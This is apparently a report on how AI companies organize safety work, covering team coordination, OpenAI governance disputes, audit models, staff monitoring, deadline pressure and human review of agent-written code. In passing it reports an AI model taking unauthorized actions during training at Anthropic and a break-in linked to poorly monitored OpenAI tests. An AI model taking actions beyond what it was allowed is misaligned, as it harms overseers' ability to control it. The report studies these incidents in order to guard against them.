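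These results do not justify moving all planning to the top. Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems* that hierarchy both helps and hinders such systems. The experiments with captains also shared a course and a type of simulation, so they support one another less than studies in different industries would. Captains are used to a chain of command, and their exercise had a clear score. Researchers at an AI company may resist central planning more, and their teams may disagree about what a good result is.

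Mathieu and colleagues describe a field study of a three-year project at a European car company, where teams developed parts of a new product. Coordination between teams at the end of the concept phase predicted their later performance better than coordination at the end of the design phase. For an AI company, this would favor settling the order of testing and training before work begins, when it is still easy to change.

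### Close teams and neglected links

Team spirit can make it harder to coordinate with other teams. Shuffler and Carter reviewed 201 sources in *Teamwork Situated in Multiteam Systems* and concluded that trust, cohesion and even psychological safety can deepen divisions when they are strong within teams but weak between them. For example, an engineer may admit a mistake to teammates but hide it from another team. Every team could then score well on a psychological safety survey while warnings still failed to pass between teams.

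Close colleagues are easier to work with than people on other teams. *Examining Multiteam Systems Across Context and Type*, an analysis of real multiteam failures, describes members who seemed to fall back on familiar work within their own team when they needed to work with other teams. This pattern seemed stronger when the teams came from different organizations. Because the analysis covers failures, it cannot show how often members of successful multiteam systems did the same.

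Teams can fail to coordinate even when they like each other and want the same result. In a 2000 paper, Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer described one reason, which they called coordination neglect. They argued that people who organize work focus on dividing it up and improving each part, and think too little about putting the parts back together. When the parts then need adjusting to fit, specialists communicate too little and underestimate how much they must translate for people outside their field.

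In the release example, a manager could address the untested launch by naming one person, when the work is divided, to confirm that the version about to launch is the one the safety team tested. Hiring more evaluators would cost more and would strengthen the safety team, whose tests were not the problem. A bonus for reaching the shared goal would not help much either, because the teams already wanted a safe release.

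Teams may be able to learn to translate better. Mathieu and colleagues describe another experiment with Air Force captains, in which training in a common frame of reference improved coordination between teams and, as a result, the performance of the whole system.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters were part of the same operation, which protected Kurds from Iraqi forces. An Air Force radar plane was there to control them all. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000).

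The operation's written plan should have kept the two groups apart or let them recognize each other. Fighters were supposed to search the no-fly zone before anyone else entered, but the helicopters had begun entering before them on their own missions. Aircraft inside the zone were supposed to use a particular radio frequency and identification code, but the helicopters were still using the ones for flights outside it. The fighter pilots' schedule did not list the helicopters, and the pilots' equipment got no answer when it queried the helicopters for the expected code. The pilots flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired, and nobody on the radar plane stopped them.

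Snook called the underlying process practical drift, in which local practice gradually departs from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the common plan to its own work, which caused no trouble while the units rarely depended on one another. When they suddenly had to, each expected the others to be following the original plan.

Practical drift differs from the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, where officials repeatedly reviewed the O-ring damage and accepted it. In Iraq, separate units changed their own habits, and nobody reviewed the changes together. An inspector who visited only the helicopter unit could have found its routine sensible and safe.

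A company could drift into the untested release in the same way. Researchers might start making small late fixes to their models, while evaluators start testing a few days early to avoid delays. Either habit might be harmless alone. Checking each team separately could miss the combination. To notice it, someone would have to follow a single release through all the teams and compare what they did with the plan.

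### The joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. OpenAI developed the models and Microsoft built products with them, so the board connected two companies that each had their own customers and deadlines.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had reportedly not obtained the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that the tests used the then unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft first denied this. It later confirmed that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said that the board approved them afterwards.

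Accounts of what OpenAI's directors knew come from participants. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that the independent directors learned of the tests only when an employee approached one director after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman told directors the joint safety board had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found it had approved only one.

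A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. It is unclear from these accounts whether Altman misled colleagues or misunderstood what others had decided.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Toner later said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security.

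Whatever Altman's intentions, directors and executives had to ask around to find out what the safety board had approved. With a shared record of each model version, the safety board's decision and its date, Toner and Murati could have answered their questions in minutes. To keep such a record, the companies would have had to agree on when a modified model or a limited test requires a new review.

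### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company said that over four years it would dedicate to this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promise could be read in different ways. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year, and that amount tripled each year. Over four years it would use 4,000 units (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700). If the team received a fifth of the original capacity every year, it would get 80 units, or 2 percent of the total. If it received a fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over four years, it would get 20 units, or 0.5 percent. Someone who remembered only "20 percent" might expect a fifth of the total, or 800 units.

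Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised share. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute the claims about the share.

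OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Altman replied to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had much more to do. Leike joined Anthropic that month, and John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work, followed in August.

The shortage could have arisen without any hostility to safety research. Other teams needed the same chips, and a product team can usually say what it will deliver next month more easily than a team working on a problem several years away. If managers decide each request separately, the longer project may lose every time, even though everyone supports it in principle. A fixed number of chip-hours each quarter, with a named person who must approve any cut, would be easier to defend than a percentage of an undefined total.

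### Embedded safety staff or a separate safety team

OpenAI's reason for dissolving Superalignment resembles the usual argument for embedding safety staff in research and product teams. An embedded safety engineer hears about a risky change while colleagues are still discussing it. Changing the design may then take an afternoon, whereas a separate team might discover the problem a week before launch. The engineer also knows the code and the people, so no handover is needed.

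The main argument for a separate team is that its members do not depend on the product team's manager for their priorities, pay and promotion. They can spend a year on work that will not help the next launch, and object to that launch without obstructing their own team's goal. Specialists are also scarce, and a separate team gives them colleagues who can check their reasoning. An engineer embedded in the product team may be the only person in a meeting who understands a particular risk, and may gradually adopt the others' views.

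Suppose an engineer embedded in a product team learns of 80 percent of risky changes in time but gets only 30 percent of those corrected, because the product manager sets the priorities. That engineer prevents 24 percent of the problems (0.8 × 0.3). A separate team that learns of 40 percent and gets 70 percent of those corrected prevents 28 percent (0.4 × 0.7). An engineer who sat with the product team but reported to the head of safety might learn of 80 percent and get 70 percent of those corrected, which would prevent 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7).

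That arrangement could also work less well than hoped, because colleagues who regard the engineer as an inspector may stop mentioning half-formed ideas. If the engineer then heard about only half of the risky changes, the share prevented would fall to 35 percent, which is still better than either alternative. These figures are invented, but the example suggests that a company should measure how often safety staff learn of a change in time and how often their objections alter it.

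Rotating staff between safety and product teams is another option. *Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems* (De Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2016) studied 236 multiteam systems of 14 people each during an Air Force leadership program. It argued that people with experience in several functions coordinate more easily with other teams but may neglect demanding work that needs a specialist. The results supported the view that regular contact with a central integration team keeps the easier coordination while preventing that neglect. Rotation alone may therefore be less useful than rotation combined with a small group that follows the whole release. The study did not compare embedded and separate safety staff, so it offers only indirect evidence on that choice.

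### Three lines of defense

Banks and many other companies use a model called the three lines of defense to decide who manages a risk and who checks that they do. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how an AI company could apply it:

- First line: research and product teams manage the risks of their own work.
- Second line: risk, legal and compliance staff provide expertise, monitor those teams and challenge their decisions.
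- Third line: internal auditors independently check whether the whole arrangement works, and report to the board of directors.

Each group would have a different task in enforcing the rule that graders must not read a model's reasoning. Whoever builds a training environment would run the automated test on it. Risk staff would keep the list of environments and could block one that failed. Auditors would look for environments missing from the list and check that a block stops training. Internal auditors are useful here because they have no training deadline to meet and can take a problem to the board without asking the managers responsible for it.

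The model is common, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey, 75 percent of internal auditors who knew the model said their organization used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence about internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. These perceptions may be wrong, especially among managers who have just passed an audit.

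Critics also point out that the people meant to challenge a decision often depend on those who made it. Risk staff who work near profit-seeking colleagues may adopt their attitudes and see only what those colleagues choose to show them. Extra layers can also create false security. Schuett quotes earlier critics of the model, who wrote that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." Sagan saw the same danger in using redundant guards.

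Auditors can also reduce their work to box-ticking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of this in audits by outside experts, and the danger applies equally to a company's own auditors. In May 2026, an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had a written plan for safety incidents would have found one, but a drill with an ambiguous alert might have revealed the weakness that mattered in June.

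*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the practical difficulties of internal auditing. Auditing a model's behavior takes scarce AI safety specialists, and the findings go out of date quickly as the model and the attacks on it change. Auditing access controls, monitoring and incident response relies more on skills that ordinary technology auditors have. Auditing who may approve or stop a release costs least, and the findings stay valid longest. A company that cannot hire enough specialists could therefore start by auditing its controls and how it makes release decisions, though this would not show whether the safety team's tests measure the right things.

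Frequent releases and the need for secrecy also make auditing difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss most of them. More frequent audits take staff away from development and safety work. Outside auditors may be more independent, but giving them access to code and model weights increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in specialists and controls what each may see. The chief auditor would still need protection from management, particularly in a company dominated by its founder.

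Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks adequately. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lets each company decide how to organize and staff that work.

### Roles in published company frameworks

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks describing how they intend to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score for risk governance, which includes assigning roles, was 20 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 49 percent, while OpenAI scored 35 percent and Google DeepMind 12 percent.

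| Role or procedure | Result across the 12 companies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for deciding whether to proceed | 10 scored at least 50% | 75%, shared by six companies |
| Executive risk officer | 8 scored 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Risk committee within management | Median of 0% | G42, 90% |
| Central team coordinating risk management | Median of 0% | Nvidia, 50% |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | 7 scored 0% | Microsoft, 50% |

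Most companies described how they would decide on a release, but few described who would independently challenge that decision or check it afterwards. Anthropic scored high for having a risk officer, but its Responsible Scaling Officer both approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees how the company carries out its framework, and so may end up checking their own decisions. Stelling and colleagues also could not tell whether the officer was mainly a decision maker or an adviser.

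The scores measure written commitments as of 2025, not practice, and companies may have revised their frameworks since. Schuett notes that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have internal auditors. A low score can therefore mean that a framework gives existing auditors no stated role in AI risk. An outsider could not tell from the framework alone whether those auditors have ever examined a model release.

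## Deadlines, targets and the monitoring of staff

Even when a company assigns every safety check to a named person, people may skip the checks as a launch approaches. Staff have limited time and tend to spend it on what their managers measure and reward.

### Why prevention earns little credit

Everyone in a company can see when a team ships a model on time, but when an engineer spends the same week finding a faulty grader before training begins, there is no visible result, and nobody can be sure the grader would have caused a problem. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), which takes its title from an engineer at a car company, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, semiconductors and telecommunications.

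Most of the organizations studied rewarded people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute. One project leader admitted to having risen that way. The rescuers then favored people like themselves, so senior management gradually filled up with rescuers, whether or not anyone opposed preventing problems.

### From schedule pressure to urgent repairs

A team that is behind schedule can work longer hours or improve the way it works. The benefits of improvement last longer but may take months to appear, so people start with overtime. When they can't work any more hours, they free up time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, while the damage appears gradually. Later, the neglected faults need urgent repair, so the team falls further behind and skips even more of this work. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

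Suppose a small team has 100 hours a month to work on the environments in which a company tests its models. It normally spends 20 hours checking them, 20 repairing faulty ones and 60 building new ones. Repairs take ten hours more each month if the team does no checks, and ten hours less if it spends 40 hours on checks. The team drops its checks for four months and then tries to recover.

| Month | Checks | Repairs | New environments |
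|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 7 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

After two months, the team that cancelled its checks has put 150 hours into new environments instead of 120, and a manager might conclude that the checks were a waste of time. Over nine months, however, the team puts in only 380 hours instead of 540. It builds nothing new in month 5, so a manager with a deadline would be tempted to cancel the checks again just as they begin to help.

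Managers can also misread why pressure seems to work. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, employees have to find six more productive hours a week. They get two by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting back on training and improvement. Their manager sees only the extra output and concludes that they had been wasting six hours a week, when the true figure was two. When the manager discovers the shortcuts, he or she trusts the staff less and watches them more closely.

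Staff then have more reason to hide problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club." Each engineer overstated progress on their own part and hid its defects, hoping that someone else's defects would be discovered first and give them time to catch up.

Some organizations escaped the trap. In 1991 the chemical company DuPont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran less of the time. Staff then played a simulation game in which planned maintenance raised costs before it lowered them. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted the program, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not.

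At an oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, that used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. The game had led managers to expect this, and they kept going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

Plants were not randomly assigned to the program, so those that joined may have had more enthusiastic managers. Repenning and Sterman also picked these two cases because they were successes. Serious AI incidents are much rarer than pump failures, which happen often enough for engineers to see within a year or two whether maintenance is working.

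### The dispute over goals

A release date is a goal, and hundreds of studies have found that specific, challenging goals improve performance. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepted this but argued that researchers had overstated the benefits and largely ignored the harm. According to the paper, goals can make people neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take bigger risks, behave unethically and learn less. They can also damage a company's culture and people's interest in the work itself.

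One of their examples is the Ford Pinto. Ford wanted a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds, cost less than $2,000 and would be ready soon. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the fuel tank turned out to be prone to fires in rear-end collisions.

A 2004 experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma supports the point about unethical behavior. Participants made words from sets of letters and scored their own results. Those with a specific target overstated their scores more often than those who tried to do their best, especially if they had narrowly missed the target.

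Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had developed much of the theory of goal setting, replied in an article, asking in its title whether the critics had "abandoned good scholarship." They objected that the critics relied on anecdotes and misdescribed some of the research, and that goal-setting researchers already knew about the pitfalls. The critics responded in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). They compared goals to a strong medicine that needs careful prescription and close supervision, and called for more research on the full range of effects.

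Both sides agree that goals direct people's effort, but they disagree about how often this does harm. A case like the Pinto cannot settle that, because nobody has counted the cars that engineers designed to equally tight targets without skipping a check. Whatever the answer, a goal such as "release by June 1" is still a problem for an AI company, because it sets a date but no standard for the quality of the tests. A second goal for quality will balance the deadline only if managers can spot a missed quality goal as easily as a missed date.

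### What watching employees does

A manager who suspects that staff are cutting corners may watch them more closely. Electronic performance monitoring means using software, cameras or sensors to record what employees do. It differs from colleagues checking each other's work because the records usually go to a manager, who may never have done the job.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined results from 70 groups of participants.

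| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 34 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 32 |
| Harmful behavior, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 | 11 |

These effects are small. If stress and monitoring both followed a bell curve, an employee who was monitored more than average would have about a 54 percent chance of being more stressed than average. The result for performance is the most awkward for employers, since improving performance is a main reason for monitoring. The uncertainty range for that result was −0.06 to 0.03, so a large average benefit is unlikely.

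*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that monitoring without a stated purpose was not associated with better performance, and that employees had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. The final version, published in 2022, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found that monitoring was associated with more stress whatever form it took.

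Monitoring may work better where quality is easy to score. *The Invisible Eye?* reports a field study in which a shorter gap between assessments was associated with better call quality, and a second study in two call centers that extended the result. A supervisor can score a phone call in minutes, but judging whether a researcher chose the right safety test may take weeks, and software that counts hours or lines of code would not help.

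Monitoring can also encourage the behavior it is supposed to prevent. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), an article by Chase Thiel and colleagues, describes two studies. In a survey, monitored employees were more likely to say they stole equipment or worked slowly on purpose. That could be because employers monitor the places where people already break rules. In the other study, the researchers told half of the participants that they would be under surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

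Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a loss of responsibility. People who feel watched start to let the watcher decide what is acceptable. The effect was weaker among employees who felt their employer treated them fairly. In an AI company, an engineer whose manager logs every completed check might do only the logged checks and stop asking whether they are enough.

### Monitoring for control and for learning

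A company monitors for control when it uses records of people's work to judge, reward or punish them. It monitors for learning when it shows them the records so that they can improve their work. The same record can serve either purpose. A list of faults that reviewers missed could help them decide what to look for next month, or count against them when they apply for promotion.

Feedback improves performance on average. According to a review by CEBMa, the Center for Evidence-Based Management, a 1996 meta-analysis of 131 controlled studies found an effect size of 0.41, which means the average person who received feedback did better than about 66 percent of those who did not. But the results varied widely, and in some situations feedback made performance worse.

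Siegel and colleagues wanted to compare monitoring meant to develop employees with monitoring meant to maintain output, but found too few studies of the first kind. Feedback from a monitoring system seemed to make employees less satisfied and more stressed, perhaps because a system that also reports to their manager is a poor source of supportive advice. Monitoring's correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it, and its correlation with stress was 0.27 and −0.02 respectively.

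Bernstein and Li (2026), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, tested what happens when employees see the same records as their supervisors. A US gas company used sensors in its mechanics' trucks and devices to track how they spent the day, and before the experiment only supervisors could see the results. Mechanics at four work centers then got direct access to their own and their teammates' figures, while those at seven others did not.

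Time the company classed as nonproductive fell by 11 percent compared with the other centers. But productive time did not rise noticeably, and much of the saved time went into whatever other activity was most convenient. Mechanics talked more about not wanting to stand out than about getting more done. One said the data led people to "conform, not excel."

The improvement was larger among mechanics who thought their supervisors gave them little support, so direct access to data may partly make up for an unsupportive manager. It is less promising as a way to get people to look for problems that nobody has defined. An evaluator who follows up a strange result may spend two days on work that a time-tracking system would class as nonproductive.

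### What staff infer when speed and safety conflict

Most companies say that safety comes first, and employees find out whether it does when work is late. In a 1980 paper, the psychologist Dov Zohar, who studied workers in 20 Israeli factories, used the term "safety climate" for employees' shared view of how high a priority safety really is. Employees form this view from the choices their managers make, especially when the safe choice would take longer. Safety climate differs from psychological safety because people may feel free to raise a concern and still know that their managers will put the schedule first.

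In a 2000 study, Zohar measured the safety climate in 53 groups of production workers and counted minor injuries over the next five months. Groups with a better climate had fewer injuries, even after Zohar accounted for how risky their work was.

Many other studies measure safety climate and accidents at the same time, so they can't show which one causes the other. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt may lower their opinion of management. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined studies that measured one before the other, and found that injuries predicted a later poor climate better than climate predicted later injuries. A survey taken soon after an AI incident would have the same problem, because it might record how staff reacted to the incident rather than the conditions that led to it.

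Another of Zohar's studies, from 2002, gives better evidence about cause. Supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety, based on interviews with the workers. They began to do so more often, and minor injuries fell. Supervisors in the comparison groups did not change. The study measured the supervisors, whose choices show everyone else what matters, instead of watching the workers more closely.

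### Pressure to release at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to keep its launch date. According to The Verge, an anonymous employee told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

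A week may be enough if the evaluators finish every test they planned. The party is more troubling, because staff who have already received the invitation can guess that a bad result would be unwelcome.

Later accounts describe similar pressure. In February 2026, ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT, and that this had prompted senior staff to leave (Criddle, 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*). This concerned long-term research in general, not only safety, but the benefits of such research, like those of prevention, come late, if at all.

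A New York Times investigation that September dealt more directly with safety testing. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw these messages. The two employees said that no extra precautions followed. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints the story, says in its headline that the company ignored them, but the executives did reply, and they gave priority to the release schedule.

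*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, includes a response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its AI development. The published accounts do not reveal how long a delay the two employees wanted, or whether better monitoring of those tests would have prevented the break-in.

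Staff also draw conclusions from how a company treats their colleagues. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they had previously been able to raise concerns and disagree openly. They denied leaking information to the press, and warned that if behavior that was normal last month can now get people fired, everyone "is left guessing where the line is." The letter gives only their side of the dispute.

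### Launches and training that the companies stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A month earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI was delaying an Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices.

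The decision not to release the model is evidence against the simplest version of the staff's complaint, that the company always puts the schedule first. It may also have changed what employees expect to happen after the next bad test result. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that days later David Robinson, the former head of OpenAI's safety reports, still called for safety measures as strict as those of the nuclear industry.

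Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company said it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring. Product teams also stopped developing new features for a while. Engineers moved to security and related work could return to their old jobs only after their team met security criteria.

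In Repenning and Sterman's terms, Anthropic accepted lower output in the short term to have fewer repairs later. Its security criteria also avoided one problem with deadlines, since a team could not finish just by waiting for a date. Such criteria work best if someone outside the waiting team decides whether the team has met them.

Both companies acted after incidents that had drawn worldwide attention, when the consequences of another failure were unusually easy to imagine. Prevention is hardest to defend after a long period without incidents, and it is still unknown whether either company would shelve a model or close profitable training environments then.

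### How a company could see prevention working

A year without a serious incident is weak evidence. If incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of having none in *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that a company has one serious incident every two years on average, and that better prevention reduces this to one every four years. The chance of a quiet year rises only from 61 to 78 percent. A manager who abolished the prevention program would still probably have a quiet year, and might take credit for the savings.

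The company therefore has to measure things that happen more often. It could compare the hours planned for checks with the hours staff spent on them, especially in the month before a launch. It could record how often a safety test finished before the company announced a release date, and how often the company moved that date because of a bad result. It could also count the faults staff found before training and those they found only afterwards. If some teams start a prevention program earlier than others, the later ones can serve as a comparison, as the other plants did at DuPont.

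Any of these measures can stop working once it becomes a target. If the company tells its on-call staff to close 95 percent of safety alerts within 30 minutes, the easiest way to comply is to mark doubtful alerts as harmless. The figures would improve, but staff would be most likely to rush the alerts that needed the longest investigation.

A target based on planted faults is harder to game. Each quarter, someone outside the team could secretly plant 20 faults, modeled on ones the company has had, in test environments and count how many the reviewers find before anyone uses the environments. Since the company knows how many faults were planted, reviewers cannot improve the score by reporting less or by relabeling what they find. The person who planted the faults would have to remove any faults the reviewers missed before they did any damage.

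Planting 20 faults a quarter gives only a rough measure of how many a team catches. If a team finds 60 percent of them in the long run, its score in any one quarter will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so a rise from 12 faults found to 14 may be luck. With 100 faults, the typical error falls to about 5 points. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted faults that all look alike, or neglect other work to hunt for them. They would have less reason to do either if the company showed them what they had missed and left the score out of decisions about their pay.

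## AI agents as members of the team

AI agents now produce much of the work that people check in an AI company. They write code, run experiments and report the results. Each reviewer therefore has more to check, and when part of the system fails, it may be a part that nobody on the staff wrote. Reviewers also rely on the agents' own reports, which can be wrong.

### How much of the work agents do

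In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). That figure does not measure how well anyone understood the code, because "steering" a change could mean an hour of close reading or a single line of instructions. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

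Ordinary software companies already have trouble keeping up with the code that agents write. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which coding agents significantly increased the amount of code written but not the amount of software shipped. Human review used up the time the agents had saved. Review times rose by 49 percent and requests for review nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report.

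### A reviewer's week

Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week to review code. Colleagues submit 40 changes a week, so each gets 45 minutes. One change in ten has a fault, and the engineer catches 80 percent of the faults. Agents then take over writing the code and submit 120 changes a week, but only one in 20 has a fault.

| Who writes, and how the engineer reviews | Minutes per change | Faults submitted | Share caught | Faults missed |
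|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write 40 changes | 45 | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Agents write 120, and all get equal time | 15 | 6 | 40% | 3.6 |
| Agents write 120, and the 20 riskiest get half the time | 45 or 9 | 6 | 53% | 2.9 |

The last row assumes that the 20 riskiest changes contain half the faults and that nine minutes is enough to catch a quarter of the faults in the rest.

The agents make half as many mistakes per change as people did, but if the engineer divides review time equally among the changes, more than four times as many mistakes get through as before. A manager who tracked only mistakes per change would see an improvement. To let through no more mistakes than before, the engineer would have to catch 87 percent of them in a third of the time. Spending 45 minutes on every change would preserve the quality of review, but the backlog would grow by 80 changes a week.

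### Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

The engineer's catch rate may also fall because bad changes are rarer. Nine in ten changes were fine when people wrote the code, and 19 in 20 are fine with agents, so the engineer has more reason to expect that the next one will be fine too.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this problem in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Automation complacency means watching an automated system too little and so missing its failures. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, such as overlooking a fault because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, such as following bad advice even though other information contradicts it.

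In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at this than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the system's failures efficiently, regardless of its reliability.

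Complacency depends on other tasks competing for attention. Someone with several tasks takes attention away from the one that seems to need it least. Every check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. Skipping a check usually has no visible consequence, so people get little feedback to correct the habit.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not cure complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent bias. With experience, engineers learn what a fault looks like, but their attention remains limited, and they have also spent months seeing the agent be right nearly every time. Adding a second person may not solve the problem, because the bias also affects teams.

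The psychologist Neville Moray objected that people who miss a failure are not necessarily complacent, since it is sensible to check a reliable system only occasionally, and doing so means missing some failures. He argued that researchers should first work out how often an ideal observer would check. If a review costs $100, a missed fault costs $1,000 and one change in 20 has a fault, even a perfect review saves only $50 on average, which is less than it costs. If a missed fault costs $100,000, the same review saves $5,000 on average. But a reviewer may form habits on hundreds of changes where a missed fault would cost little, and apply them to the one where it would cost a lot.

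Most of this research used cockpit simulations and similar monitoring tasks. A code reviewer reads finished work and can take longer over it, so the effect may be larger or smaller in an AI company.

### People paired with an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) tested how people work with an AI partner. They randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either another person or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report, using a shared workspace and a chat window. The agent could write, edit, choose images and send messages, but only people could submit an ad. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human, but nearly 95 percent of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

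| Measure | People with an AI partner, compared with people who had a human partner |
|---|---|
| Ads submitted per person | 50% more |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Text quality, on a seven-point scale | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality, on the same scale | 0.14 points lower |

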